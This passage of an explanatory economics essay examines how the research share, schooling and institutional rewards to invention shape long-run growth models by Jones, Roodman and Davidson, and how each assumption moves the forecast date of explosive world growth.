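That slowdown could be a long way off. So few people work in research that countries have plenty of room to add more, even if their populations stop growing. Jones suggests that the number of researchers in the world could rise by a factor of three or even seven as China, India and other countries develop. A sevenfold rise would be demanding but not absurd, since Denmark had about 8,500 full-time equivalent researchers per million inhabitants in 2023, according to Statistics Denmark's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants*. That is roughly seven times the world average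 in 2018.

If r = 1/3, tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise technology by 44%, and a sevenfold increase would raise it by 91%. Jones assumes that half of the gain might arrive within a century, which would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. A faster expansion would bring the gain sooner. Without population growth, a threefold increase could keep research effort growing by 3% a year for 37 years, and a sevenfold increase could do so for 66 years.

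Rich countries have also left much of their own talent unused. Women made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. By one estimate that Jones cites, removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual US growth over the next century. Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and girls and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this exposure even when their maths scores are equally good. Drawing on these groups could raise the quality of researchers as well as their number, because researchers would be chosen from a wider part of the population.

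China's expansion is already well under way. It produced almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it produced 25% more than the United States, according to Fernald and Jones. By 2024 it had narrowly overtaken the United States in total R&D spending, with $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion, according to OECD figures reported in Hourihan's *It's Official*. Known world R&D spending grew by $400 billion between 2020 and 2023, and China accounted for $173 billion of that growth, according to Gresser's *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (2026).

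The number of researchers can also fall, as Gresser's title indicates. Government R&D budgets fell by more than 5% in real terms in 2025 across the nine countries that had reported by March 2026, and by 7.9% in the United States, according to the OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026). Governments fund only part of R&D, so total research effort did not necessarily fall.

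How far China has offset the slowdown elsewhere depends on how much of its research advances the technological frontier. In Jones's figures for the OECD countries, China and Russia combined, research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1991 to 2003 and by 3.0% a year from 2003 to 2018, so growth hardly slowed. But some Chinese research only helps the country catch up with technology that already exists elsewhere. Jones does not know how much weight to give the country's research. If he leaves it out and counts only the OECD countries, growth in research effort has already slowed by about a third.

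## Education as a driver of growth

Most researchers now have degrees, so the research share could hardly have risen as it did without more schooling. Education also makes other workers more productive and affects the average researcher's ability. A model that combines these effects in one number can easily count the same gain twice or omit a gain.

### Three routes from school to output

Schooling enters the US growth accounts directly through h, human capital per worker, which measures how much a worker's skills add to production. Other things equal, 10% more human capital produces 10% more output without new ideas.

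Schooling also affects technology, A, through research effort. Let u be the share of workers with a university degree and v the share of those graduates who do research, so that the research share s equals u·v. If z is the average ability of a researcher, research effort is

R = z · u · v · L

More graduates raise u, which enlarges the pool of potential researchers. Better training raises z, while a change in who becomes a researcher can raise or lower it.

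In the United States, growth in the share of the labour force with a degree accounts for the whole rise in the research share. Data in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) imply that the share with a degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to 39% in 2021. The proportion of graduates doing research fell from 8% to under 6%, but the research share almost tripled, from 0.8% to 2.2%. These shares are higher than the official ones because the paper classifies workers by how they describe their own jobs. The figures do not establish what caused the rise, since demand for researchers may have drawn people to university.

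Double counting is also most likely with the pool. If u doubles and nothing else changes, the research share doubles too, and at r = 1/3 technology eventually ends up 26% higher. A modeller can credit that gain to either education or the research share, but crediting it to both would count it twice and give 59%. The US accounts credit it to the research share, so their line for education covers only h and understates schooling's contribution.

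Spending data can cause a similar error. Suppose the number of researchers stays the same, but each becomes 10% more able and earns 10% more. Dividing research spending by the wage for a fixed amount of ability correctly gives 10% more effort. Multiplying that result by z would count the improvement twice and give 21%. Dividing by researchers' average pay would leave out the improvement, because average pay also rises by 10%. In the November 2024 version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu argue that Bloom and colleagues leave out such improvements by dividing spending by the average pay of male graduates.

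But some gains from schooling do occur twice. If schooling improves researchers' skills as much as other workers', long-run output per worker is proportional to h^(1+r), so a 10% rise in h adds 10% through production and another 3.2% through technology.

### Turning years of school into human capital

Economists usually infer skill from wages. Among people with similar work experience, each extra year of school goes with a wage that is higher by a roughly constant percentage. If ψ is that percentage and S is average years of schooling, then

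h = e^(ψS)

Jones uses ψ = 0.07 in his US accounts. If average schooling rises from 9 to 13 years, h rises by a factor of e^(0.07 × 4), or 1.32. Spread over 40 years, this adds 0.7% a year to output per hour.

In this formula, the growth rate of human capital, h, depends on the number of years of schooling added, whatever the starting level. Steady growth in h therefore requires schooling to lengthen by the same amount every decade.

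The wage return is an imperfect measure of what school adds. More able people tend to stay in school longer, and employers may pay for a degree because it signals ability, so the return may overstate the skills that school provides. The wage return also leaves out benefits to other people, including any new ideas. It may vary with the level of schooling too. In a 1999 comparison of countries, Robert Hall and Charles Jones assumed a return of 13.4% for each of the first four years, 10.1% for each of the next four and 6.8% for each year after that. On those figures, the first four years of school raise human capital by 71%, while going from 8 to 12 years raises it by 31%.

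### Slower gains and a ceiling

Growth in schooling has already slowed in the United States. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), found that average schooling rose by about 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between the 1870s and about 1950, then hardly at all for those born over the next fifteen years or so. This slowdown affected the workforce only gradually, because its average schooling kept rising for decades as older people with less schooling retired.

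At the earlier pace, another century would add eight years of schooling, so someone who now finishes at 20 would study until 28. Each added year would shorten a 45-year career by about 2%. Schools can still improve what they teach in a given year, but the number of years cannot grow indefinitely.

Because 39% of workers already have degrees, u can also rise by a factor of at most 2.6. At r = 1/3, technology would eventually be 37% higher if every worker had a degree and both the share of graduates doing research and their ability stayed the same.

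Human capital (h) stops adding to growth as soon as average schooling in the workforce stops rising. The extra technology growth from a larger pool of graduates instead fades over decades after the pool stops growing, as it does whenever the research share stops rising.

### Schooling as a choice by parents

Many growth models assume a set path for schooling, such as one more year per decade, regardless of how fast technology improves. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), Oded Galor and David Weil instead model schooling as a choice parents make for their children, which technology affects.

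Parents in their model care about their own consumption and about their children's total earning power, which depends on both the number of children and the skills of each. Raising a child takes a fraction τ of a parent's time, and educating the child takes a further fraction e. Once parents earn comfortably more than subsistence, they devote a fixed fraction γ of their time to children, so the number of children n satisfies

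n · (τ + e) = γ

More education for each child therefore means fewer children. Human capital h rises with education e but falls with the rate of technical change g, because rapid change makes old skills obsolete. Galor and Weil assume that education helps people adapt, so an extra hour of it is worth more when technology changes faster. Parents choose the e that gives the most human capital per hour spent on a child, h/(τ + e).

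For example, suppose τ = 0.15 and h = (e + 0.075)/(e + 0.075 + g). If technology improves by less than 7.5% per generation, parents choose no education. If it improves by 60%, which is about 2% a year for 24 years, they choose e = 0.14. Each child then takes 0.29 of a parent's time instead of 0.15, so the number of children falls by almost half.

Technical change depends in turn on population and education. In a small, uneducated population, technology improves too slowly for education to be worthwhile, and parents use extra income to have more children. Population growth gradually speeds up technical change until parents begin to educate their children. Education then speeds up technical change further, which raises the return to education again. At first, rising incomes let families afford both more children and more schooling, but eventually the cost of educating each child outweighs the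 effect of higher income on family size, and fertility falls.

Education therefore has two opposite effects on acceleration. It strengthens the link from technology to more technology, but it also causes the demographic transition, which ends the link from output to population. The feedback loop through education also weakens because schooling has diminishing returns. If population stops growing, education and the rate of technical change both settle at constant levels.

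Fertility in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before mass schooling, while in England it began to fall in the 1870s, about a century after industrialisation started. Rising returns to education may have contributed to both declines, but something else must help explain when they began.

A curve fitted to world output also implicitly includes the effect of schooling. If researchers' human capital rose with technology as A^η, this would add ωλη to the feedback exponent b, just as a rising research share adds ωλm. But in Galor and Weil's model this term is zero for most of history, appears once technical change passes a threshold, and later fades, so a single exponent for 12,000 years would average over all three periods.

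The feedback is also slow. Even if faster technical change led parents to invest more in education now, most of the children affected would not start work for 15 or 20 years. A forecast of the next decade can therefore reasonably treat schooling as a trend set outside the model, though this is a poor simplification when modelling the past two centuries.

### How able the added researchers were

As the pool of graduates grows, the researchers drawn from it may not be as good as earlier ones. If the people best suited to research already went to university in 1960, researchers recruited later would have been less able on average, and research effort would have grown less than the number of researchers.

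Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect from pay. They start with the National Survey of College Graduates, in which people report what they mainly do at work. They count as researchers those respondents who have jobs in or related to science and engineering and mainly do research or development. They then apply the share of researchers in each occupation to census data going back to 1960.

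In this model, people differ in a general ability that makes university worthwhile, in research ability, and in ability at other graduate jobs. They go to university if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, then choose the kind of work that suits them better. Wages and costs change over time, but the spread of abilities in the population stays fixed, so average researcher ability can change only because different people choose research.

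Two patterns in the data determine the estimate. First, pay became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as expected when universities admit less able people. Second, among the people the survey followed over several years, researchers who later left research had earned 5.2% less than those who stayed, after adjusting for gender, race and ethnicity. Other graduates who later moved into research had earned 13.4% more than those who did not. This suggests that people on the border between the two kinds of work are less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate outside research.

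Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the average ability of US researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, with a sampling error of a few percentage points. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of university education.

The research share rose by a factor of 2.85, but correcting for the fall in ability to 47% of its initial level leaves research effort per worker only 35% higher. The correction lowers the growth of effort by about 1.2 percentage points a year, which raises estimates of the returns to research.

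Selection lowers researchers' average ability only while their share of workers is rising, so Ekerdt and Wu treat it as a temporary drag on research. The duplication of research that λ describes, however, gets worse as the number of researchers grows, even if their share stays the same.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that selection caused all of the widening in graduates' pay. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so wider economic changes may explain part of the widening among graduates. Taken literally, the result means that each researcher added since 1960, relative to the size of the workforce, contributed about a fifth as much as the average researcher of 1960, which seems very low.

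Other evidence supports a decline but doesn't confirm its exact size. Scientists and engineers in a survey of Americans who were young in the late 1990s had lower and more varied test scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. In US patent data, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent figures could partly reflect differences in experience, or the growing amount that new inventors have to learn.

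Immigration makes the size of the fall even less certain. The estimated fall is 37.6% from 1970 to 2021, a period for which the data include workers' birthplaces. It shrinks to 31.7% if differences in ability explain all the gaps between immigrants and US-born workers. Ekerdt and Wu regard that case as an extreme bound because it implies that the average immigrant is more able at research than about 95% of US-born workers.

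These estimates also leave out any improvement in researchers' skills from better teaching, because the model holds the population's abilities fixed. The full fall in z could therefore be smaller than 52.6%.

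## Institutions that reward invention and investment

When a government grants patents, pays for science or stops seizing merchants' goods, people can expect to earn more from inventing or investing. A growth model can represent these changes with π, the fraction of output that goes to inventors, and f, the fraction that people reinvest in capital. A higher π draws more people into research, and a higher f gives workers more machines and buildings.

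### Two fractions of output

In an economy with the standard production function and steadily improving technology, long-run output per worker is proportional to

f^(α/(1−α))

With α = 0.4, raising f from 12.5% to 25% eventually makes output per worker 59% higher, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The same is true of raising π when ideas get harder to find, though the extra growth from a higher π can take much longer to fade.

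The result is different if the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns. In the earlier example of a capital-only economy, output was K^1.5 and became infinite after 200 years. Doubling f doubles that economy's growth rate at every size, so output becomes infinite after 100 years. Incentives to invest would therefore matter far more for growth than they do today if machines could do workers' jobs.

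Roodman's model with many inputs keeps both fractions fixed from the Stone Age onwards. Jones lets π change in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (working paper 1999, published 2001). His model has no capital, so f plays no role.

### From payment to population

Output in the model depends on labour, ideas and land. Because the amount of land is fixed, doubling the number of workers without new ideas cuts output per worker by about a fifth.

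Inventors receive a fraction π of output, and the people who make goods share the rest. If s is the research share, L the number of workers and Y output, then

pay per inventor = πY / (sL)

pay per goods worker = (1−π)Y / ((1−s)L)

People can move freely between inventing and producing goods, and they choose whichever pays better. The two jobs pay equally only when the share of workers who invent, s, equals the share of output that inventors receive, π. If inventors receive 5% of output but only 2% of workers invent, each inventor earns about 2.6 times as much as a goods worker, so more people become inventors until they make up 5% of the workforce.

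This exact match depends on labour receiving all of the output, which happens in the model because nobody owns the land. If landowners took a third of the income from making goods, a π of 5% would give a research share of about 7%. The match also assumes that people invent for money.

The inventors improve technology through the idea production function. Better technology raises income, which affects births and deaths. People in the model want both consumption and children, and raising children takes time away from work. A higher wage lets people close to subsistence afford more children. At higher wages, the earnings they would give up matter more, so they have fewer children. Death rates fall as income rises. Jones fitted these relationships to rough historical figures. In his fit, population hardly changes at an income of $250 per person, grows by 1.8% a year at about $4,500 and by 0.8%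 at $20,000, and stops growing near $50,000.

A rise in π, the fraction of output paid to inventors, leads to more ideas, higher incomes and, until fertility falls, more people. But π is exogenous, so the model does not explain why it changes, and richer societies do not automatically pay inventors a larger fraction of output.

### Working back to π

No records show what fraction of output went to inventors in ancient times, so Jones infers it from population. His simulation starts in 25,000 BC with 3.34 million people and runs in 25-year steps. He sets λ at 3/4 and φ at 1/2. For the twentieth century, he sets π, the fraction of output that goes to inventors, at 5%. This is higher than the roughly 3% of GDP that advanced countries spend on research and development because he wants to include ideas that those figures miss. Population growth since 1900 then determines δ, the constant for research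 productivity.

For each earlier interval between two population figures, he finds the π that makes the simulated population reach the second figure. For example, world population rose from 610 million in 1700 to 900 million in 1800, which requires a π of 0.88%. In other intervals, population grew so slowly that the simulation would overshoot even with no new ideas, so he sets π to zero and lowers productivity, as a war or famine might. For the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck, he lowers productivity to 68% of its normal level.

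The resulting π is 0.003% between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. It stays between 0.1% and 0.5% from 5000 to 500 BC, when people built the first cities and developed writing, metal tools and better ships. It is 0.4% in the nineteenth century, so the 5% assumed for the twentieth is about twelve times as high.

### What drove the increase in ideas

The number of new ideas each year is δ·π^λ·L^λ·A^φ, so any increase is the product of three factors, from π, population (L) and past discoveries (A). Between the first interval and the twentieth century, yearly ideas in the model increase about 110,000-fold. The rise in π contributes a factor of 245, population a factor of 108 and past discoveries a factor of 4. π itself rose about 1,500-fold, but duplicated work reduced its contribution, π^λ, to 245.

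Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, in which π accounts for about 47% of the increase, population 40% and past discoveries 12%. In the working paper, Jones calls the rise in payment to inventors the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth, though he adds "arguably" in the abstract of the published version.

That caution is justified because the ranking depends on the starting date. The table below shows the same calculation from later starting dates, using the factors Jones reports for each interval.

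| Twentieth century compared with | Factor from π | Factor from population | Factor from past discoveries | Share of increase due to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 47% |
| 5000 BC–1 CE | 9 | 77 | 3.8 | 28% |
| 1500–1900 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 55% |

From 5000 BC onward, population contributes almost twice as much as π. The factor of 245 is large partly because π was close to zero in the first interval, when population grew by only 660,000 people in 15,000 years. If population had not grown, π would have been zero and its contribution infinite. Population figures for that period are too uncertain to support a precise factor.

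The calculation also uses the population at the start of each interval, so it probably understates population's contribution. For the twentieth century, it uses the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900, although the world had more than three times as many by 1990.

The comparison with 1500–1900 starts from much better data, and π is the largest factor there too. However, this result depends heavily on the 5% that Jones assumed for the twentieth century.

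### A delay of three centuries

To see how much the twentieth-century jump mattered, Jones reran the simulation with π held at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4% forever. Incomes still took off, but more than 300 years later.

In this model, population and ideas alone can produce an industrial revolution, and institutions affect when it happens. In another run, Jones kept π constant at 0.5% throughout history, with a different value of δ, and still got thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sharp rise at about the right time. The population in that run was too large, so he let π vary.

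As in Kremer's model, this result requires r to be larger than the exponent on land. In Jones's values, r is 1.5 and the exponent on land is 1/3, so the condition holds easily. If it failed, technology would still improve and population would still grow, but income per person would never take off.

Jones also ran the simulation into the future, with π held at 5%. Growth in consumption per person peaks at a little over 2.5% a year around 2125 and then declines. Consumption per person rises from about $3,100 in 2000 to $25,900 in 2100 and $197,000 in 2200 (in 1990 dollars). Total output grows by about 3.7% a year over the twenty-first century, far short of explosive growth. The demographic transition stops extra output from producing extra people, and a constant π does not raise growth further. In the very long run, growth falls to zero because Jones assumes population growth does.

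He warns readers not to take these predictions seriously. Simulated population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years later than it did in reality, and the population exceeds 25 billion by 2100. With φ = 0 instead of 1/2, it would pass 250 billion. A more realistic population would include fewer inventors, so consumption would grow more slowly unless something else raised research effort.

### Everything else that π contains

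The population data determine only the product δ·π^λ. Jones keeps δ constant, so any change in inventors' productivity appears as a change in how much society pays them.

If better science and education doubled δ between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the same population data would imply a nineteenth-century π of about 1.0% instead of 0.4%. The rise to 5% would then be fivefold instead of twelvefold, and Jones's run that delays the take-off by 300 years would have removed the effects of science and education along with the change in payment.

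A doubling is plausible. Mokyr (2004) argues in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* that invention before 1750 produced little sustained growth mainly because people did not understand why their techniques worked. They made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science. Finding out what others already knew also became easier, thanks above all to the printing press. Better understanding and easier access to knowledge would both make a given number of inventors more productive, even if their pay stayed the same.

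Jones's values for π may also reflect gains from trade. According to Mokyr, economies grew before 1750 mostly because safer trade, better credit and larger markets let people specialise. In Jones's procedure, productivity can fall below normal but never rise above it, so when trade supported a larger population, the simulation counts the increase as the result of new ideas, and therefore of a higher π.

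Some of the estimates for individual centuries are implausible. π is zero for 1,600 of the 2,500 years from 500 BC to 2000, including 1100 to 1500 and the seventeenth century. Europeans developed mechanical clocks, spectacles and printing with movable type between 1100 and 1500, and the telescope in the seventeenth century, though a π of zero, taken literally, means that nobody invented anything. Jones had too little data to estimate a low π and low productivity at the same time, so the zeros are partly a result of his method. π also falls by half between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when industry was spreading.

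Jones chose π to match population, not income, so income data provide a further test of the model. In the simulation, consumption per person grows by only 0.08% a year in the nineteenth century. According to estimates he cites, actual world income per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1750 to 1850 and 0.88% from 1850 to 1950. The model therefore puts too much of the take-off after 1900, when he introduces the jump in π.

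The early values also depend on φ. A higher φ means that past discoveries help new ones more, so the model requires fewer inventors in recent times relative to ancient ones. For high values of φ, π reaches about 5% around 5000 BC. Jones considers this implausible given the history of property rights, which is partly why he chose φ = 1/2. Because that history influenced his choice, the low ancient values are not independent evidence that institutions were poor. The finding that π was much higher in the twentieth century than in the thousand years before it is more robust, since it holds for every φ he tried.

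### The dispute over property rights

Economic historians had proposed institutions as a cause of modern growth long before Jones simulated them. Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that people invent and invest when they expect to keep enough of the gains, and that growth was slow for so long because people usually could not expect this. In 1989, North and Barry Weingast argued that the decisive improvement came in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained more control over the king's taxes and borrowing. They cited the falling interest rate on government debt as evidence that property had become safer.

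Gregory Clark rejects this account in *Institutions*, a draft chapter of his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*. He compares England in 1300 and 2000 on twelve conditions that economists consider good for growth. England in 1300 does better on five, including low taxes and stable money, and equally well on another five, including security of property. Farmland prices between 1200 and 1349 varied little from decade to decade, which would be surprising if owners feared losing their land. Yet technology barely advanced between 1200 and 1500.

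Clark enters a question mark for 1300 for the remaining two conditions, personal safety and rewards for creating knowledge. Because π measures these rewards, his comparison tests incentives to invest better than it tests incentives to invent. In response, he argues that efficiency growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution before incentives to innovate improved significantly.

*Institutions, Property Rights, and Economic Development in Historical Perspective* (Angeles, 2011) examines capital and ideas separately. Investors who fear expropriation demand high returns, but private capital in England earned only about 5% a year from the mid-1400s onward, and the Glorious Revolution had no visible effect on that rate. Taxes took no more than about 6% of national income before 1688, even counting payments to the church, and about 20% by the end of the eighteenth century. People were also willing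 to make large investments. England had 6,082 mills in 1086, even though a medieval mill lost about a tenth of its value each year. Printing presses cost between 4 and 10 years of a craftsman's wages but had reached 205 European cities by 1500, about half a century after Gutenberg.

Together, these findings are good evidence against a sudden rise in the security of capital around 1688, but returns on capital may be a weak measure of that security. Angeles found no relationship between real interest rates and income across 169 countries between 1980 and 2008. He infers that domestic firms in poor countries face less risk of expropriation than economists usually think. But the same pattern would appear if interest rates reflected that risk poorly.

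Even a real increase in investment may not have started with institutions. Clark's *The industrial revolution* describes capital accumulation in that period as a response to faster efficiency growth. If f, the share of output invested, stays constant, investment rises when better technology raises output. In the nineteenth-century United States, however, f itself rose.

Angeles argues that patents were neither new nor especially useful when industrialisation began. Northern Italy had them in the fifteenth century and the Netherlands in the sixteenth, but neither had an industrial revolution then. An English patent during the Industrial Revolution cost the equivalent of $37,000 in 1998 money. He cites a study of the 1851 and 1876 world fairs, which found that inventors had patented only 11% of the British exhibits and 14% of the American ones. Countries without patent laws exhibited just as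 many innovations per person and won a disproportionate share of the medals.

Patents can also slow invention. James Watt used his patent to block a rival's improved steam engine for a time. In the idea production function, a patent may therefore raise π while lowering δ, so that more people do research but each achieves less. Jones's model includes only the rise in π.

This evidence is weaker against π than against patents, because π also includes prizes, patronage and any profit an inventor makes by being first to sell a product. Angeles stresses that such profits exist without legal protection. In *A Farewell to Alms, through p.272* (2007), Tyler Cowen agrees with Clark that most major inventors of the period earned little, but takes a broader view of incentives. He argues that from the late Middle Ages, Europeans became better at working in groups, building on each other's advances and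 learning from competitors. This plausibly explains why invention increased, but it concerns how productive inventors were more than the share of output they received, so in the model it belongs in δ.

Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, defends the importance of property rights while accepting that they were fairly secure from the thirteenth century, at least for the wealthy. He argues that the problem was the limits on what owners could do with their property. Inheritance rules prevented many landed families from selling or mortgaging their estates, and nobody could mortgage the roughly one quarter of England's arable land that villagers held in common around 1700. The wars that followed 1688 forced the government to build a modern financial system. That system encouraged reforms that let landowners borrow against their land to pay for canals, roads and factories. These reforms were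 most rapid from the 1750s.

Hodgson's account fits the timing better than North and Weingast's, since English growth accelerated after about 1760, some seventy years after the Glorious Revolution. It is also mainly about f, the fraction of output that goes into capital, which Jones leaves out. Hodgson calls his account a hypothesis, because few figures exist on how much land people used as security for loans.

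Nearly all of this dispute is about Europe before 1900, but the most important jump in π in Jones's simulation comes later. The research share did rise after 1950, according to official counts, though it stayed far below 5%. Secure property and patents were already centuries old in England by then, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Public science budgets, company laboratories and the spread of university education are more plausible causes, and only some of them work by paying inventors more.

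## How the predicted date of rapid growth moves

When a forecast extends the historical record, its predicted date of rapid growth depends on whether the research share, schooling and institutions keep changing as they did in the past.

### From a growth rate to a date

In the curve that Roodman fitted to gross world product (GWP), the depreciation term is negligible at today's output, so the growth rate g is close to c·Y^b, where Y is output. Each 1% rise in output then raises the growth rate by b%. Because output itself grows at the rate g, the growth rate rises at b·g, which means

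dg/dt = b · g²

This has a simple solution, because 1/g falls by exactly b every year. The time it takes growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

t = (1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / b

At 3.5% growth, 1/g is 28.6, and at 30% it is 3.3. With b = 0.55, the fall of 25.2 takes 46 years.

| Starting growth | Feedback exponent b | Years to 30% growth | Date, counting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.55 | 20 | 2039 |
| 7% | 0.35 | 31 | 2050 |
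| 3.5% | 0.55 | 46 | 2065 |
| 3.5% | 0.35 | 72 | 2091 |

These dates are illustrative. The 0.55 is Roodman's preferred estimate, 7% is roughly the growth his curve implies for 2019, and 3.5% is close to the world economy's actual growth. The 0.35, which nobody has estimated, represents a case in which 0.2 of the exponent came from something that has since stopped. The formula also leaves out random shocks, though its date of 2039 is only four years before the median that Davidson reports for Roodman's full model.

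Most of the time before explosive growth passes while growth is still low. With b = 0.55, growth takes 26 years to rise from 3.5% to 7%, another 20 to reach 30%, and 6 more to become infinite. Defining explosive growth as 20% a year instead of 30% would bring the date forward by three years. Changes to the starting rate, or to the feedback over the next few decades, move the date far more.

### Three readings of a rising research share

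If the research share supplied 0.2 of Roodman's 0.55, and λ = 1, meaning that researchers do not duplicate each other's work, then the share must have risen by about 15% each time output doubled. It would have roughly tripled between 10,000 BCE and 1700, which is plausible.

If this feedback continues, b stays at 0.55 and explosive growth arrives after 46 years. Output would grow about 50-fold in that time, and the research share would slightly more than double. About a quarter of 1% of the world's workers do research now, so the share would still be under 0.6% and its 100% limit would not affect the date.

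The ceiling could be lower if, for example, governments stopped expanding research budgets or countries ran short of people suited to the work. If the research share stopped rising once it was 50% above today's level, b would fall to 0.35 when growth had reached about 11%. The whole transition would take 52 years, only six more than with no ceiling, because the slowest part would already be over by then.

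The research share might instead have risen because of a one-off change, such as governments deciding to pay for science, that was largely unrelated to the size of the economy. Fitting a curve to output would still make the resulting acceleration look like an effect of output. If the change is complete, b is 0.35 from now on and the wait for rapid growth is 72 years. The date would be the same if economic growth had been raising the share but that feedback had already reached its ceiling. The forecast therefore depends on whether the share will keep rising, whatever made it rise before.

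The differences are much larger if the research share accounted for the whole exponent. It could have done so if land's exponent is 1/3 and ideas get harder to find as quickly as modern US data suggest.

| Research share | Supplies 0.2 of the exponent | Supplies all 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising with output | 46 years | 46 years |
| Rises with output, then stops 50% above today's level | 52 years | never; growth levels off at about 5% |
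| Rose once and has stopped | 72 years | never; growth stays at 3.5% |

In the right-hand column, the growth rate is proportional to the research share. A sevenfold rise in that share, which would bring the world to about Denmark's level, would raise growth from 3.5% to 24.5%, which is still short of explosive. The same fitted curve is therefore consistent with explosive growth arriving in the 2060s or never.

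### When population stops following output

Even the case with a 72-year wait assumes too much acceleration, because the remaining 0.35 of the exponent comes from the feedback loop between output and population, which the demographic transition broke. Whether growth would still accelerate without that loop depends on φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones.

Davidson calculates that growth in Roodman's model with many inputs accelerates only if φ is above about −0.67, assuming that population follows a path set outside the model and capital has an exponent of 0.4. Roodman's estimate of φ from the full data is 0.2, which implies acceleration even when extra output brings no extra people. Applied to data from 1000 CE onwards, the same method gives −1.3, which implies steady growth. Davidson suggests that the 0.2 estimate may include the effects of one-off improvements in institutions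 for research and business innovation.

A rising research share could have the same effect. As an earlier section explained, Roodman's 0.2 is the sum of φ and m, where m describes how strongly the research share rose with technology. If m was above 0.87, then φ is below −0.67 and there is no acceleration to extrapolate. For m to be that high, the share of output going to research would have had to rise by at least 80% each time technology doubled. That is a steep rise, but less steep than would be needed for the research share to explain the whole feedback exponent.

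The record since 1900 supports the view that the feedback stopped. Economies at the technological frontier grew roughly ten- to fifteenfold over about 120 years with little sign of acceleration, even though they spent a growing fraction of their output on research. Davidson points out that Roodman's model predicts acceleration even with this fraction held constant, so the record is further from the model than the growth figures alone suggest. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the predicted median.

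Earlier slowdowns ended, and this one might too. World output grew only 1.7-fold from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. But the current slowdown has lasted through a 5.4-fold increase in output in the half-century after 1970, which makes random bad luck a less convincing explanation for it.

Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a self-described speculative blog post, attributes the slowdown to the demographic transition. It begins with the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who in 1960 fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, but the curve fitted the data well. Population diverged from the curve almost immediately afterwards. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

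Scott Alexander argues in his post that economic growth had depended on population growth, and stopped accelerating at about the same time as population growth did. He acknowledges that a growing fraction of people became researchers, but thinks this change was too small to replace the missing population growth. He adds that AI could restore the feedback that had accelerated economic growth.

The post overstates how regular the earlier trend was. It claims that an economist in ancient Egypt or medieval Burgundy could have extended the trend to predict explosive growth in the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. When Davidson fitted Roodman's model to data ending in 1600, the median predicted year was 2951.

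### Starting from today's growth

Roodman's forecast starts from a growth rate about twice the actual one. His model treats the shocks in each period as independent, so the weak growth since 1990 doesn't affect the growth it predicts afterward.

Davidson's alternative, the growth multiplier model, starts from actual recent growth. He splits the history of GWP into periods in which output rises by the same factor, then divides each period's average growth by that of the period before to get a growth multiplier. For instance, output doubled between 1977 and 2000 and again by 2019, and growth in the later period was 1.19 times as fast.

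To forecast, the model draws one of these historical multipliers at random and multiplies the latest growth rate by it. If growth is 4% and the multiplier is 1.25, growth in the next period is 5%, and output takes 14 years to double. The model repeats this for each following period. It also adds each drawn multiplier to the list for later draws, so a simulated run of slowing growth makes further slowing more likely.

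The growth rate has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of output, so growth still accelerates in the typical forecast. But the median year for explosive growth moves from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widens from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870.

The date formula accounts for most of this delay of about 40 years. Starting from 3.5% instead of 7% adds 26 years. An increase of 40% per doubling, slightly less than the 46% in Roodman's fit, corresponds to a b of about 0.49 and adds another six years. The rest seems to depend on how Davidson divides up history. He prefers periods in which output rises 1.6-fold, but with periods in which it doubles, the median is 2071, close to the formula's answer.

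Anchoring can also be too strong. In the growth multiplier model, a period of slow growth lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion. Davidson thinks some return to the longer trend is likely, so he regards Roodman's dates as too early and his own as too cautious in this respect. He suggests that a model in which shocks fade gradually would be more realistic, but he did not build one.

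### How firm the later date is

Growth in ancient times may be of little use in predicting growth in this century, so Davidson also tested giving older observations less weight. The left-hand column below shows the weight of an observation from 1820 relative to one from 2000.

| Weight on 1820 | Median date, periods of 1.6-fold growth | Median date, periods of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 2088 | 2072 |
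| 53% (his preference) | 2093 | 2075 |
| 38% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 26% | 2130 | 2090 |
| 5% | 2274 | 2105 |

With his preferred settings, there is a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of simulations it never happens. He considers the last two rows of the table unreasonable, because their forecasts for a century or more are based almost entirely on the last 50 years.

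He also removed the oldest data altogether. The growth multiplier column here uses his preferred weights.

| Data begin in | Median date, Roodman's model | Median date, growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

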